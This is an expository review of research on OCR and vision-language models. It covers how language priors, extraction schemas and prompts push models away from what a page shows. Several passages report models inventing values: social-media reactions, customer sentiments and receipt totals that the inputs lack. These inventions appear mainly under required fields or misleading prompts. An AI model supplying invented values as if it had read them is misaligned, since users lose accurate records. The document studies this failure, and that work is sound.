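Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, changed the words on 112 English pages and tested how well DeepSeek-OCR read them. The model compresses a page into between 64 and 400 visual tokens. In one version of the pages, they replaced important words with absurd ones that look similar, so "published in other issues of the Speaker" became "breadboxed in other whispers of the Squeaker". In another, they swapped two letters in 10% of the words, and in a third, they replaced the whole text with random letters. The table shows the model's precision in three modes, from the fewest visual tokens (Tiny) to the most (Base).

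| Text on the page | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.0% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Absurd replacement words | 76.8% | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| Two letters swapped in 10% of words | 78.1% | 88.1% | 93.8% |
| Random letters throughout | 19.8% | 42.1% | 61.7% |

With enough visual tokens, absurd sentences had little effect on precision, which fell by 0.6 points in Base mode but by 11 points in Tiny mode. In one example, the model changed "Squeaker" to "Square" and the ordinary word "rebound" to "rebroadcast". In Base mode, swapped letters reduced precision by 4.2 points, more than absurd sentences did.

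Liang and colleagues also shuffled all the letters in some words. Those results are less reliable, because their tables show the same figures at every page length whether 5% or 10% of words were shuffled, yet the averages differ.

The study of Ancient Greek and Arabic books found a similar contrast between context and spelling. Shuffling the order of the words had little effect, so Karamolegkou and colleagues also mixed up the letters within each sentence, keeping only the lengths of the words. They compared the output with the text actually on the page and found these percentage-point increases in median character error rate.

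| Systems | Greek | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional engines (2) | 2.8 to 6.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |
| Vision-language models (5) | 12.6 to 42.5 | 10.6 to 26.2 |

In both languages, every vision-language model was affected more than either traditional engine. Karamolegkou and colleagues note that the models may be more sensitive to unfamiliar character sequences, so this result alone does not show that they turned the nonsense back into real words.

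Arabic raises a further problem because each letter's shape depends on its neighbours, so moving letters also changes their shapes. The researchers measured how many letter shapes changed, and how joined letters and line length changed. None of these measures consistently predicted the loss of accuracy, although the researchers could not rule out some effect.

On ordinary scans of the same kinds of books, the vision-language models' errors were real words more often than the traditional engines' were. In Greek, 27% of the vision-language models' misread words were attested words, compared with 17% and 21% for the traditional engines. In Arabic, the share was 45%, compared with 22% and 34%. Rewriting would produce this pattern, but a visual mistake can also produce a real word by chance.

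These experiments suggest that on clear pages, a word's spelling matters much more than whether it makes sense in its sentence. This is reassuring for the invoice example, since a sharply printed "80" is as well formed as "30". But absurd replacements and shuffled words make a whole page strange without creating a strong expectation of one particular wrong word, which a standard payment term might do.

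### When the image is poor

The probability rule predicts that context matters more as the visual evidence gets weaker. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving models natural text and text with shuffled characters, then reducing the image resolution from 1,288 to 448.

At full resolution, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 was 3.6 percentage points more accurate on natural text than on shuffled text. At the lowest resolution, the gap was 31.0 points. Two other models, dots.mocr and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, lost 56.8 and 51.8 points of accuracy on shuffled text.

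The gap depends on the visual encoder as well as on language. Liu and colleagues trained two versions of their own encoder. One also had to reconstruct the page image, which was meant to preserve fine details such as strokes.

| Accuracy at the lowest resolution | Natural text | Shuffled text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without image reconstruction | 84.7% | 55.4% | 29.3 points |
| With image reconstruction | 87.4% | 72.1% | 15.3 points |

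Better visual detail nearly halved the gap. A large gap can therefore arise because the model gets too little visual detail and reasonably uses context to compensate, as well as because its language prior is too strong. Using context this way helps with natural text. Without image reconstruction, Liu and colleagues' model read 84.7% of natural text correctly, compared with only 55.4% of shuffled text.

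The same reasoning applies to DeepSeek-OCR, whose precision in Tiny mode was 88.0% on natural text and 19.8% on random letters. Liang and colleagues conclude that most of its accuracy in the compressed modes comes from "linguistic hallucination, not visual recognition". But "hallucination" is misleading, because the output for natural text was mostly correct. The model combined weak visual evidence with good predictions about the text. The danger is that its output would look equally fluent on a page where those predictions were wrong.

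Other models also did worse on random letters. Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 98.7% to 56.8%, while the traditional system PaddleOCR-v5 fell only from 94.4% to 89.5%. MonkeyOCR-3B, which Liang and colleagues class as a vision-language model, still scored 80.0%, so the weakness varies considerably among such models. The random text mixed capital and lowercase letters, and pairs such as "O" and "o" are hard to tell apart without context. PaddleOCR-v5's high score shows that the print was mostly readable, but that system may also have worked from a sharper image of each line.

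Real documents contain random-looking strings too. Lee and colleagues gave models 150 product compliance documents and asked for Amazon's ten-character product codes. They measured performance by F1, which is high only if a system finds most of the codes and reports few wrong ones. When the models read the pages directly, Qwen3.5-4B scored 93.8%, InternVL3.5-4B 47.5% and Qwen3-VL-4B 35.3%. When docTR transcribed the pages first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the codes in the text, the score was 96.1%. That comparison reflects Claude's ability to find the codes as well as the quality of the reading.

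### Is scrambled text a fair test?

Scrambled text may cause errors that have nothing to do with the model's expectations. A common word is often a single token, while a scrambled version usually needs several, in an order the model has rarely or never seen, and each extra token is another chance for an error. Liu and colleagues raise this problem about their own experiment. Because of it, a drop in accuracy on scrambled text does not measure the strength of the language prior.

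The types of error in FaithC4 support part of this objection. For Qwen3.5-4B, 52% of the errors at scrambled words were within two character edits of the printed string, and only 27% matched the original word. The errors close to the printed string may be ordinary slips in copying an unfamiliar sequence.

But several results are hard to explain by tokenization alone:

- In FaithC4, every vision-language model misread a larger share of scrambled English words than of random strings. For olmOCR the rates were 4.81% and 1.41%. Random strings are at least as unfamiliar, so they should have caused more errors if unfamiliarity were the main problem. The two traditional engines had almost the same error rate on both. One complication is that the random pages contained fewer altered words.
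- At full resolution, Liu and colleagues' model read shuffled text with 99.7% accuracy, even without image reconstruction. Unusual token sequences were clearly no great obstacle when the image was sharp, although they could become one when it was blurred.
- Training raised Qwen3.5-2B's score on CHAOS-Bench from 4.0% to 59.9%, so the model could write most of the altered words. Lee and colleagues also reduced errors just by telling models not to correct the text.

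The strongest evidence of rewriting is an output that exactly matches the original word. Trouble with tokens would more often produce another nonsense string.

The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust overall drops in accuracy as a measure of expectation, but it does not explain the rewriting itself. Counts of restored words are more informative. They range from under 1% of scrambled words for some FaithC4 models to 14.9% of errors in GlitchText's familiar passages, so no single rate applies to all documents.

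### Unusual clauses, totals and form values

None of these experiments directly tests the influence of document type. A direct test would take a standard document and change something readers expect, while keeping the print clear. It could change "Net 30" to "Net 80" on an invoice, reverse a standard clause in a contract, or alter a total so it no longer matches the items above it. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind.

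The existing tests leave out these cases. FaithC4 never alters numbers, and CHAOS-Bench turns words into nonsense instead of replacing them with other valid words.

The test would not be difficult to run. Researchers could print "Net 30" and "Net 80" on otherwise identical invoices, then print the same two strings on pages where neither is more likely, such as a list of random labels. If each string looked the same on both kinds of page, and models misread "Net 80" as "Net 30" more often on the invoices than on the other pages, document type would be the likely cause. Both strings are ordinary text of the same length, so the test would largely avoid the problem with tokenization.

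The result is hard to predict from current evidence. Models copied most misspelled words in FaithC4 and handled absurd sentences well when the image was sharp, which suggests they would usually copy "Net 80" too. The CHAOS-Bench results suggest the opposite, since models replaced or lost most of the rare, small changes on otherwise normal pages. An unusual payment term is also a rare, small change, but the model has probably seen it before, unlike a nonsense word.

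## Experiments that change the fields the model must fill

In field extraction, researchers can keep the document the same and change the form the model has to fill in. If the answers change, the form caused the change. For example, the plumbing wholesaler's invoice has no purchase order number, so a model asked for one can answer truthfully only if the form allows an empty value.

### How a schema reaches the model

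Developers usually ask for extracted fields in JSON, a text format that pairs each field name with a value. A schema, which defines the fields, can mark a field as required. It can also let a field hold any text or restrict it to a fixed list of values, such as "EUR", "GBP" and "USD" for a currency.

The simplest approach is to paste the schema into the prompt. The schema then works like any other instruction, so the model can fail to follow it, for instance by replying in prose that the invoice has no purchase order number.

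The other approach is constrained decoding. Software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determine which tokens can come next. At each step, the software sets the probability of every invalid token to zero and scales up the rest so they add up to 1. The model can no longer skip a required field or answer in prose.

A schema that limits the allowed values can turn a correct reading into a wrong value. For example, an invoice might clearly say 80 days when the schema allows only 30, 60 or 90. The figures below are invented, and each answer counts as a single token.

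| Payment terms | Model's own probability | After the grammar blocks invalid values |
|---|---|---|
| 80 days (printed) | 97% | 0% |
| 30 days | 2% | 67% |
| 60 days | 0.6% | 20% |
| 90 days | 0.4% | 13% |

The most likely output is now "30 days". It looks like a misreading, although the model read the page correctly.

Many systems use both approaches. *Lot Machine* (2026), a project that extracts lots from German auction catalogues, put the schema in the prompt for some runs and enforced it during decoding for others. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* feature turns the schema into a grammar and automatically adds a system prompt that explains the expected format. The schema therefore affects how likely the model is to produce each value, as well as which values it can produce at all.

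### Why a field name can act as a claim

A field called "purchase_order_number" suggests that the document contains a purchase order number. According to Google Cloud's *Structured output* guide, models use field names and descriptions when they generate a response.

Including a field in the schema suggests that the document contains it. This is partly justified, because developers tend to ask for fields that their documents usually contain. But the same schema may be used for thousands of invoices, so it doesn't indicate whether this particular invoice has a purchase order number. A model that treats the request as evidence about the page counts a general expectation twice, as with the hint about 30-day terms.

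The model may then fill the field with a real value that belongs elsewhere, or invent one. *UNIKIE-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of field extraction, has an example of each error: a net total in the field for the gross amount, and an address that appears nowhere in the image. Examples like these cannot show whether the schema caused the error. Testing that requires asking the same question about the same input in several formats.

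### One question, three answer formats

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, ran this experiment on thirteen language models, using text rather than page images as input. The main set was 40 made-up social media posts, each with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but no reply text. The models had to describe how people had reacted, which nobody could know from the input.

Each model answered in three formats:

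- two to four sentences of prose, in which it could explain that the replies were missing
- a JSON schema with an escape value in every field, either "insufficient_evidence" or null
- a JSON schema with required fields and no escape values, which asked for a sentiment from a closed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quotation

An answer counted as a fabrication if it made a concrete claim about the reactions. A program checked the JSON answers, and a language model judged the prose answers, agreeing with a second judge 93% of the time. The table shows the share of trials with a fabrication.

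| Model | Prose | Schema with escape values | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Seven other open models | 82% to 100% | 98% to 100% | 100% |

Each percentage is based on 40 trials, except for Opus's two JSON results, which are based on 53.

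GPT-5.5 changed the most. It invented a reaction in one of 40 prose answers, in none of the answers with escape values, and in all of the answers with required fields. When the fields were required, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had not been given. Its prose answers show that it could detect that the replies were missing.

Haiku's result was 0% because it refused the required form in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it could not fill the fields honestly. Opus refused in 39 of its 53 trials. Software that expects JSON would treat these refusals as errors, but errors are easier to notice than invented records.

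Usman concludes that "the form itself causes hallucination". This describes GPT-5.5 well, but most of the other models less well. Sonnet fabricated slightly less often with a schema than in prose. Most of the open models already fabricated in over 90% of their prose answers, so the required fields could hardly raise the rate. The question alone was enough to make these models fabricate. Asking how people reacted suggests that there are reactions to describe, much as a field name suggests that there is a value to find.

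The four commercial models also ran through their makers' coding tools, which may add hidden instructions. Usman argues that such instructions would make the measured effect smaller, but they could also make it larger if they encourage the model to follow formats strictly.

### What a rate of 100% measures

When a required field has a fixed list of options and none means "not available", a model that can't find the information in the document must either break the format or enter a false value. The 100% figure therefore shows that GPT-5.5 followed the format. It doesn't show that the model inferred that people's opinions were mixed, or that it would have invented a reaction if the form had let it answer that none was available.

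Constrained decoding makes this problem worse. Usman ran five open models with the schema enforced as a grammar, 40 times each for two versions of the schema. In one version the closed lists had no escape value, while in the other the models could choose "insufficient_evidence" from the lists and null for the remaining fields.

| Model | Fabricated, no escape value | Fabricated, escape value allowed | Trials with an escape value for "controversy level" |
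|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 0 of 40 |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 100% | 0 of 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98% | 100% | 9 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 3 of 40 |
| Phi-4 14B | 100% | 100% | 0 of 40 |

In the runs without an escape value, the grammar blocked every answer that lacked a sentiment, so a rate near 100% was almost guaranteed. These runs therefore provide little evidence about how the models would behave if they had a choice, although Usman takes the results as evidence that the earlier rates did not depend on voluntary cooperation.

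The runs with an escape value are more informative because the models could have answered truthfully. None of the five models ever used it for the sentiment, themes or quotation, but two used it for a less important field, the level of controversy. In a typical case, the model gave a positive sentiment, listed three themes and invented a quotation, then reported insufficient evidence about controversy.

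Usman thinks the models notice the escape value but choose not to use it when that would mean giving no answer. Two of the models did use it, but only for controversy, and the results don't show why. Controversy may simply be harder to guess from a post than sentiment. The other three models never used it, so their results are no evidence that they noticed it.

Without enforced decoding, escape values worked for some models. GPT-5.5 and Opus used them nearly every time. Gemma 4 26B used them in 40% of trials and fabricated less often than when it answered in prose, although Usman writes that all nine open models ignored the option. Sonnet, a commercial model, used them in only 10%. A developer who adds an escape value therefore still has to test, on documents known to lack the field, whether the chosen model uses it.

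### Invented sentiments and honest quotations

A second experiment used 20 customer support tickets. Each listed details such as the priority, the length of the call and the number of earlier contacts, but had the note "call audio not transcribed" in place of the conversation. The schema had fields for the customer's sentiment, main complaints and a representative quotation.

GPT-5.5 never fabricated in prose or with escape values. With required fields, it fabricated in all 20 trials, but not in every field:

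| Required field | Type | Trials with an invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Customer sentiment | Closed list | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | List of text items | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quotation | Free text | 0 of 20 |

The model wrote "no quote available" in the quotation field. A text field allows such a remark even if the schema defines no option for a missing answer, but a closed list without that option does not.

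The sentiments also had some basis. GPT-5.5 inferred from a high priority and three earlier contacts that the customer was "frustrated". This is a sensible guess and might be useful to a manager who wanted a prediction, but it is wrong as an extracted value because nobody recorded what the customer said or felt. A model could make the same kind of inference on an invoice by using the supplier's address to fill in a missing currency.

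None of the three Claude models fabricated anything on the tickets in any format. When the fields were required, Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose all 20 times. Opus returned valid JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason, which a program could detect more easily than a prose refusal. When Usman included the transcripts, GPT-5.5 and the Claude models filled every field correctly, so the refusals did not come from a general reluctance to fill in the form.

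Sonnet invented a crowd's reaction in 90% of trials in one experiment but never invented a customer's in the other. A model's behaviour on one kind of form is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour on another. One possible reason for the difference is that the ticket schema demanded the words of a specific person, which makes the invention more obvious.

### When an instruction conflicts with a required field

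Usman told six models not to infer sentiment and to say explicitly when there was no data about reactions. In an earlier version of the task, this instruction reduced fabrication in prose responses from 39% to 4%.

When the fields were required, it made no difference for four of the six models (GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma models). Phi-4 went from fabricating every time to never fabricating, filling the form with nulls instead. Opus had already resisted the required form and continued to do so.

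Each model had only ten trials with the instruction. Ten fabrications out of ten are compatible with a true fabrication rate as low as about 72%, so the test could have missed a modest benefit. The instruction also conflicted with the closed list. GPT-5.5 could not name a permitted sentiment without inferring one, and Phi-4 obeyed the instruction by entering nulls that the schema did not allow. The test shows which request each model prioritized when the two conflicted, but it does not show that instructions fail when the schema allows a truthful answer.

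### Receipts without totals

In a short text, a model can determine with certainty that the replies are missing. On a page image, it has to search the whole page, and small print may be unreadable after the service shrinks the image. This makes it harder to determine that the replies are missing, so expectations could have more influence. PhantomFill did not test this.

Dan Corin (2024) tried something similar with images of fake receipts in *VLMs Hallucinate*, an informal test of two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Corin wrote four versions of a receipt schema in Protobuf, a language for defining data structures, and put the schema in the prompt.

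Both models extracted an ordinary receipt correctly with all four schemas. Corin then removed the values for subtotal, tax and total but left their labels on the page. In five of eight runs, the model supplied at least one of the missing values. When Corin removed the labels too, the model did so in two of eight runs. A printed label with no value beside it may make a model more likely to supply one, but eight runs are too few to establish a difference.

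Corin repeated the test three more times for the receipt with labels. With the first test, that makes eight runs per schema, four for each model.

| Schema | Runs with a supplied value |
|---|---|
| Basic | 8 of 8 |
| With comments | 4 of 8 |
| With item comments | 1 of 8 |
| With optional fields | 5 of 8 |

The receipt stayed the same, so this comparison comes close to the test for priming, although any value a model gives here is one it added, not a character it misread. The schema's wording seems to have mattered, since the basic version failed every time and one of the commented versions almost never did. Marking the fields as optional did not reliably stop the models from filling them.

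A model can sometimes supply a missing value without guessing. It can calculate a subtotal by adding up the items, for example, and some users would want that. Supplying a missing tax amount is harder to justify unless the receipt gives the rate. Corin counted supplying either value as a failure.

### A newer test on real documents

Velrim's *Extraction APIs invented values for 17% of the fields* (2026) reports a larger comparison. Velrim sells one of the six systems it tested, but it published its analysis plan in advance and released the raw outputs. It gave the systems 124 real documents, including receipts, invoices and registration forms, and asked for 96 fields that the documents did not contain. On average, the systems invented a value for 17% of these fields. Mistral's system did so for 40%, and the other five did so for 10% to 17%.

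Velrim ran two of the models both with and without constrained decoding. It also added "trap" fields, which could not exist in the given type of document.

| Model and method | Absent fields with an invented value | Trap fields with an invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, unconstrained | 17.0% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, constrained | 12.8% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, unconstrained | 10.8% | 37.9% |
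| GPT-5.4-mini, constrained | 10.4% | 39.9% |

The differences between the two methods are well within the margins of error. Both models left most absent fields empty even with constrained decoding, so the schema must have allowed some kind of empty answer. This fits the interpretation of PhantomFill that enforcing a schema does harm mainly when the schema has no truthful option. The test is too small to rule out a moderate effect, and rate limits caused about 14% of the Gemini requests to fail.

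Trap fields never occur in the type of document being read, so the document type gives a model no reason to expect them. GPT-5.4-mini still filled almost 40% of them. Being asked for a field by name may have been enough to suggest that a value existed. Trap fields were also filled more often than ordinary absent fields, but this is weaker evidence because the two sets came largely from different kinds of documents.

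Results on handwritten forms are similar in scale. In *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026), most models correctly recognised at least 85% of empty fields. Inventing values for absent fields is therefore a common error on real documents, but it happens far less often than on PhantomFill's required forms, where it was nearly certain.

### What providers say about absent values

Google Cloud's documentation explains that marking a field as required forces the model to provide a value, and that if the prompt has too little information, the model relies mainly on its training data. Google recommends letting fields be null, which it says helps reduce hallucinations. Its *Structured outputs* guide for the Gemini API also warns developers to check for answers that fit the schema but are wrong.

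OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide requires every field to be present, but developers can imitate an optional field by allowing null as well as the normal type. The guide warns that the model always tries to follow the schema, so it can hallucinate when the input is unrelated to the schema. It suggests telling the model to return empty values in that case.

Escape values are easy to define incorrectly, as one of OpenAI's examples shows. The example allows a temperature unit to be text or null, but also restricts it to a list containing only "F" and "C". JSON Schema, the standard language for such schemas, requires a value to satisfy both conditions, so null is invalid. OpenAI's service may be more lenient, but adding null to the list avoids the ambiguity.

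Anthropic allows at most 24 optional fields per request, and at most 16 fields that accept more than one type, such as text or null. A form with 30 fields that might each be blank exceeds both limits. For schemas that are too complex, Anthropic suggests making more fields required and having the model supply a default value where a reasonable one always exists. That advice suits software settings better than documents, where a default can hide a missing value. An empty string, or an extra entry such as "not_present" in a list of allowed values, would let the model mark a value as missing without counting towards either limit.

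A default can even be the correct answer under a benchmark's rules. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that asks models to turn images into JSON, includes a prompt with rules for required values that the model cannot find. If the schema supplies no default, the model should enter "#" in a text field and the first permitted value in a closed list. An invoice without a currency would therefore get "EUR" if that came first in the list, and the output would not show whether the model had read the currency on the page or filled in a default.

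### What optional fields and escape values achieve

Optional fields and escape values solve slightly different problems. According to the *optional vs null* guide from dottxt, which makes constrained-decoding software, an optional field may be missing from the output, while a nullable field is always there but may contain null. Null means the question was asked and the answer is unknown, whereas a missing field could also mean that nobody asked.

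A weather example from Google Cloud shows what happens to missing values in required and optional fields. The input gives no wind speed for Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, and no humidity for Monday, Wednesday or Friday. Wind speed is required but can be null, so the sample output has a null for each of its three missing days. Humidity is optional, so the output leaves it out on the days it is missing.

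An optional field lets the model skip a value but does not stop it from inventing one, as happened with the receipts. The field name still suggests that there is something to find. Making every field optional also creates work for the software that uses the output, so dottxt's *Optional Fields* guide recommends requiring only the fields that an application cannot work without. That helps only if those fields are always on the page. An accounts system, for example, may need an invoice number that the page does not contain.

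The word "required" can have different meanings. The extraction service unidoc leaves out values it cannot find, including those its schema marks as required, according to its documentation page *Why is a field missing from the response?*. The page gives the example of an invoice whose required line items are missing from the output.

An escape value also has to differ from every real answer. In *From Pixels to Structure* (2026), which extracts JSON from images of archival records, a yes-or-no field must be "false" if the information is missing or illegible. Someone using the data later cannot tell whether the record said "no", said nothing, or was too damaged to read. Entering zero for a missing amount creates the same problem. Separate values for "not present" and "unreadable" would keep these cases separate and show a clerk which pages to check again.

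Training can make models more likely to use an escape value. The templates in the *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* have an empty string in every field, so the model's input already contains the correct answer for a missing value. The model's training data included documents with empty fields, and training penalized it both for filling those fields and for leaving out real values. *Unveiling the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Model in Controllable Generation* (2025) reports that a null placeholder in the schema substantially reduced hallucination in text-only diffusion models.

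The penalty for leaving out real values matters because a model could avoid inventing values by returning a blank form. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a benchmark of Indian medical prescriptions, counts a blank as a miss if a human annotator could recover the value. In Velrim's test, Velrim's own system invented values for 11.5% of absent fields, one of the lower rates, but it left blank about 12% of the fields that were on the page, compared with about 4% for the other systems.

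## Experiments that change what the prompt says

The wording of a prompt can affect what a model reads, as a list of required fields can. A prompt can make a claim about the page, supply a draft transcription to work from, or include an instruction about how to read. For example, a clerk who asks a model to check the plumbing wholesaler's invoice might mention a total of €1,480.00 when the invoice shows €1,430.00, paste in a transcription of the page from older OCR software, or add an instruction such as "copy everything exactly, without fixing the spelling".

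Researchers can change any of these without changing the image, so the experiments come close to the test for priming. But they have tested false assertions mostly on photographs, where a model counts objects or describes a scene instead of reading print.

### Asking for more objects than the image shows

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, three open models with about 7 billion parameters each. The researchers asked each model how many objects a photograph showed, and kept only the photographs for which its count was correct. They then asked it to describe one to five more objects than the photograph showed, such as four waterlilies when there were three.

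With two to four objects in the photograph, the models usually gave the true number. They followed the prompt's overstated number in roughly 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when it was off by one. Above four objects, they followed it in up to 80% to 90% of cases, and the size of the overstatement no longer mattered much. Given a photograph of nine cats and a prompt about 59, models readily described 59. Besides repeating the number, they described objects that were not there.

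The models followed the prompt more often when their own count was less certain. When simply asked to count, they gave the true number a high probability for up to four objects, but spread more of the probability over neighbouring numbers for larger groups. The correlation between these probabilities and following the prompt was moderate for Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro (0.37 and 0.46) but only 0.1 for LLaVA-OneVision.

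This partly fits the probability rule, which gives a hint more influence when the visual evidence is weak. A model that can't distinguish nine cats from ten in a photograph can reasonably accept the user's "ten". But nine cats look nothing like 59, so an ideal reader would reject "59". A model that accepts it has either given the prompt far too much weight or treated the number as part of its task instead of a claim to check.

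The effect also appeared with colours, and it largely disappeared when the researchers disabled a few attention heads. They did not test text. A model has to find and count nine cats in a photograph, whereas the "3" in €1,430.00 is in one place and may be clear. Sharp print may therefore be more like the photographs with few objects, where the models mostly resisted the prompt. Even there, a number that was off by one misled them fairly often, and €1,480.00 differs from €1,430.00 by a single digit.

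### Wrong details inside larger questions

A user can also assume a wrong detail while asking about something else. *Knowing What Not to Answer* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) tested this with photographs and questions that each contained one checkable error, which could be in a count, a pattern, or a digit or letter of visible text.

Each photograph came with two questions. One was only about the false detail, such as whether four elephants were visible. The other mentioned it in passing, such as what large object lay in front of the four elephants. The table shows how often models handled the false detail correctly. For the last column, the prompt also included instructions on when to correct a false assumption.

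| Model | Detail on its own | Inside a larger question | Inside a larger question, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63% | 14% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% | 38% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88% | 40% | 57% |
| InternVL3-78B | 35% | 12% | 16% |

Larger questions were scored more strictly, because a model had to correct the false detail and also answer the rest of the question accurately. This probably explains little of GPT-5's 49-point drop, because larger questions lowered its score by at most 10 points on the benchmark's other four kinds of question, such as those asking for something the image does not show.

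A model with a low score may still have counted the elephants correctly, because an answer failed the test if it named the object on the ground but did not correct the number of elephants. That would still be a problem for the clerk, who could ask which items make up the €1,480.00 total, get an accurate list, and never learn that the total is wrong.

Training helped much more than guidance in the prompt. Kim and colleagues trained the small model InternVL3-2B on 1,300 examples, and its score on larger questions with a false detail rose from 10% to 82%. The test questions came from the same process as the training examples, so the gain may be smaller on questions people write.

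They do not report results for visible text separately. There also appears to be no published experiment that puts a wrong word, name or amount into questions about invoices or similar documents.

### Accompanying text that favours a wrong answer

When users ask a model about an image, they often include other text, such as a caption or a search result. Le Thi Thanh, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpful Text Hurts*, changed only this text and kept the image, question and answer options the same. They tested six open models on four sets of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about images and videos. The table gives the average accuracy over all combinations of model and question set.

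| Accompanying text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Accurate and relevant to the question | 87.3% |
| None | 77.1% |
| Accurate but not relevant to the question | 77.0% |
| Unrelated to both image and question | 77.0% |
| Contradicts the image but supports no particular answer | 76.9% |
| Contradicts the image and supports one wrong answer | 54.6% |

In one example, the image shows boys building sandcastles, and "fighting" is one of the wrong options. The harmful text makes that option look right without using the word, by describing two boys wrestling and shoving each other in the sand.

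On average, inaccurate text did almost no harm unless it pointed to a particular wrong answer, in which case accuracy could fall sharply. InternVL3.5-4B answered 88.6% of the science questions correctly without accompanying text and only 35.5% with text that supported a wrong option. Larger models were not reliably more resistant to such text. On the same questions, Qwen2.5-VL scored 49.3% with 3 billion parameters and 37.3% with 7 billion.

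Length may explain part of the difference between the two kinds of inaccurate text. For the science questions, the text supporting a wrong answer averaged 53 tokens, while the text that only contradicted the right one averaged 6. For the video questions, the averages were closer, at 14 and 10 tokens. The difference in accuracy there was about 10 percentage points, which is still clear but much smaller than on the science questions.

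Every prompt warned that the text might be irrelevant, incomplete or inaccurate and told the model to use it with caution. The warning did not prevent the errors. It may have reduced them, but Le Thi Thanh and colleagues did not run the test without it.

A wrong total in a clerk's message resembles the harmful kind of text because it is relevant and plausible and gives one specific wrong answer. An old transcription full of nonsense characters may be closer to the unrelated text, which the models mostly ignored.

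### Drafts of Urdu handwriting

A supplied draft is an earlier transcription that the user includes in the prompt with the page image. It is usually only partly correct, so a model can benefit from it only by distinguishing the correct parts from the errors.

In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition*, Yaqoob, Azfar and Khan (2026) gave four models 2,465 images of single handwritten lines. Each model read the lines without a draft, then with a draft from Tesseract, and then with one from UTRNet, a recogniser for printed Urdu. The drafts had a CER of 72.2% for Tesseract and 30.8% for UTRNet.

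| Model | CER from the image alone | CER with Tesseract's draft | CER with UTRNet's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 17.2% | 16.1% | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.6% | 25.8% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.6% | 48.3% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.6% | 59.8% | 33.6% |

The results from the image alone are needed to judge what a draft contributes. When Gemini was given Tesseract's draft, which had an error rate of 72.2%, its own error rate was 16.1%. From the image alone, it was already 17.2%, so the draft reduced Gemini's errors by only about 6%.

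UTRNet's draft helped Gemini and Claude much more, even though both models read the handwriting better than UTRNet did. The draft must have been right in some places where the models were wrong, and they must have used enough of those correct readings to benefit.

Qwen2.5-VL made far fewer errors with UTRNet's draft than without it, but its output was still slightly worse than the draft itself. It improved 40.4% of the draft's lines and made 41.7% worse. Some of the loss may come from outputs in which the model got stuck repeating a phrase, as both Qwen models sometimes did when correcting drafts.

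Yaqoob and colleagues also grouped the lines by the quality of Tesseract's draft. Drafts with a CER of at most 50% reduced Gemini's errors by 14.0%, and drafts with a CER between 50% and 90% reduced them by 6.5%. For the 350 lines with worse drafts, none of the four models showed a measurable gain or loss. This sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, since Gemini's result is compatible with anything from 3.5% more errors to 6.7% fewer.

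Draft quality may not fully explain this pattern. Lines that Tesseract could barely read were probably also harder for the models, which could have limited how much any draft could help.

The prompts also complicate the comparison. The correction prompt described every draft as the work of a low-quality system that was often wrong. This may have protected the models from Tesseract's worst drafts and encouraged them to change too much of UTRNet's better ones. Only the prompt for reading without a draft asked for a character-for-character transcription, so the measured effect of a draft includes any effect of this difference in instructions.

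### Why the source of a draft matters

Drafts gave a larger relative improvement on old printed pages. *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* (Greif, Griesshaber and Greif, 2025) used 30 pages from German city directories of the 18th and 19th centuries. The drafts came from Transkribus, transcription software for historical documents, and had a CER of 3.67%. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a CER of 1.27% from the images alone and 0.84% with the drafts. GPT-4o's CER fell from 6.31% to 1.00%, which was also much lower than the drafts' CER.

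These rates ignore capital letters, punctuation and characters outside the basic Latin set. When Greif and colleagues counted them, the draft lowered Gemini's error rate by less, from 2.08% to 1.91%. By the more lenient measure, Gemini did better with the draft on seven of the ten directories and slightly worse on three. For the Riga directory of 1810, Gemini's corrected text had a CER of 1.98%, higher than the draft's 1.68%.

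In preliminary tests, Greif and colleagues also gave a model its own earlier transcription as a draft, but saw no noteworthy improvement. A likely reason is that a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so its own transcription adds little to what it can get from the image.

A training experiment with Lakota, an Indigenous language of North America, gave a similar result. In *Design Considerations in Low-Resource Archival OCR*, Wright, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models on about 35 pages. Some models learned to read the image directly, and others learned to correct a draft while also seeing the image. The best result, a CER of 3.9%, came from a model that corrected drafts it had produced before training, which had a CER of 17.1%. Overall, training with drafts was about as good as training without them, with error rates of 3.9% to 4.7% and 4.2% to 4.9% respectively.

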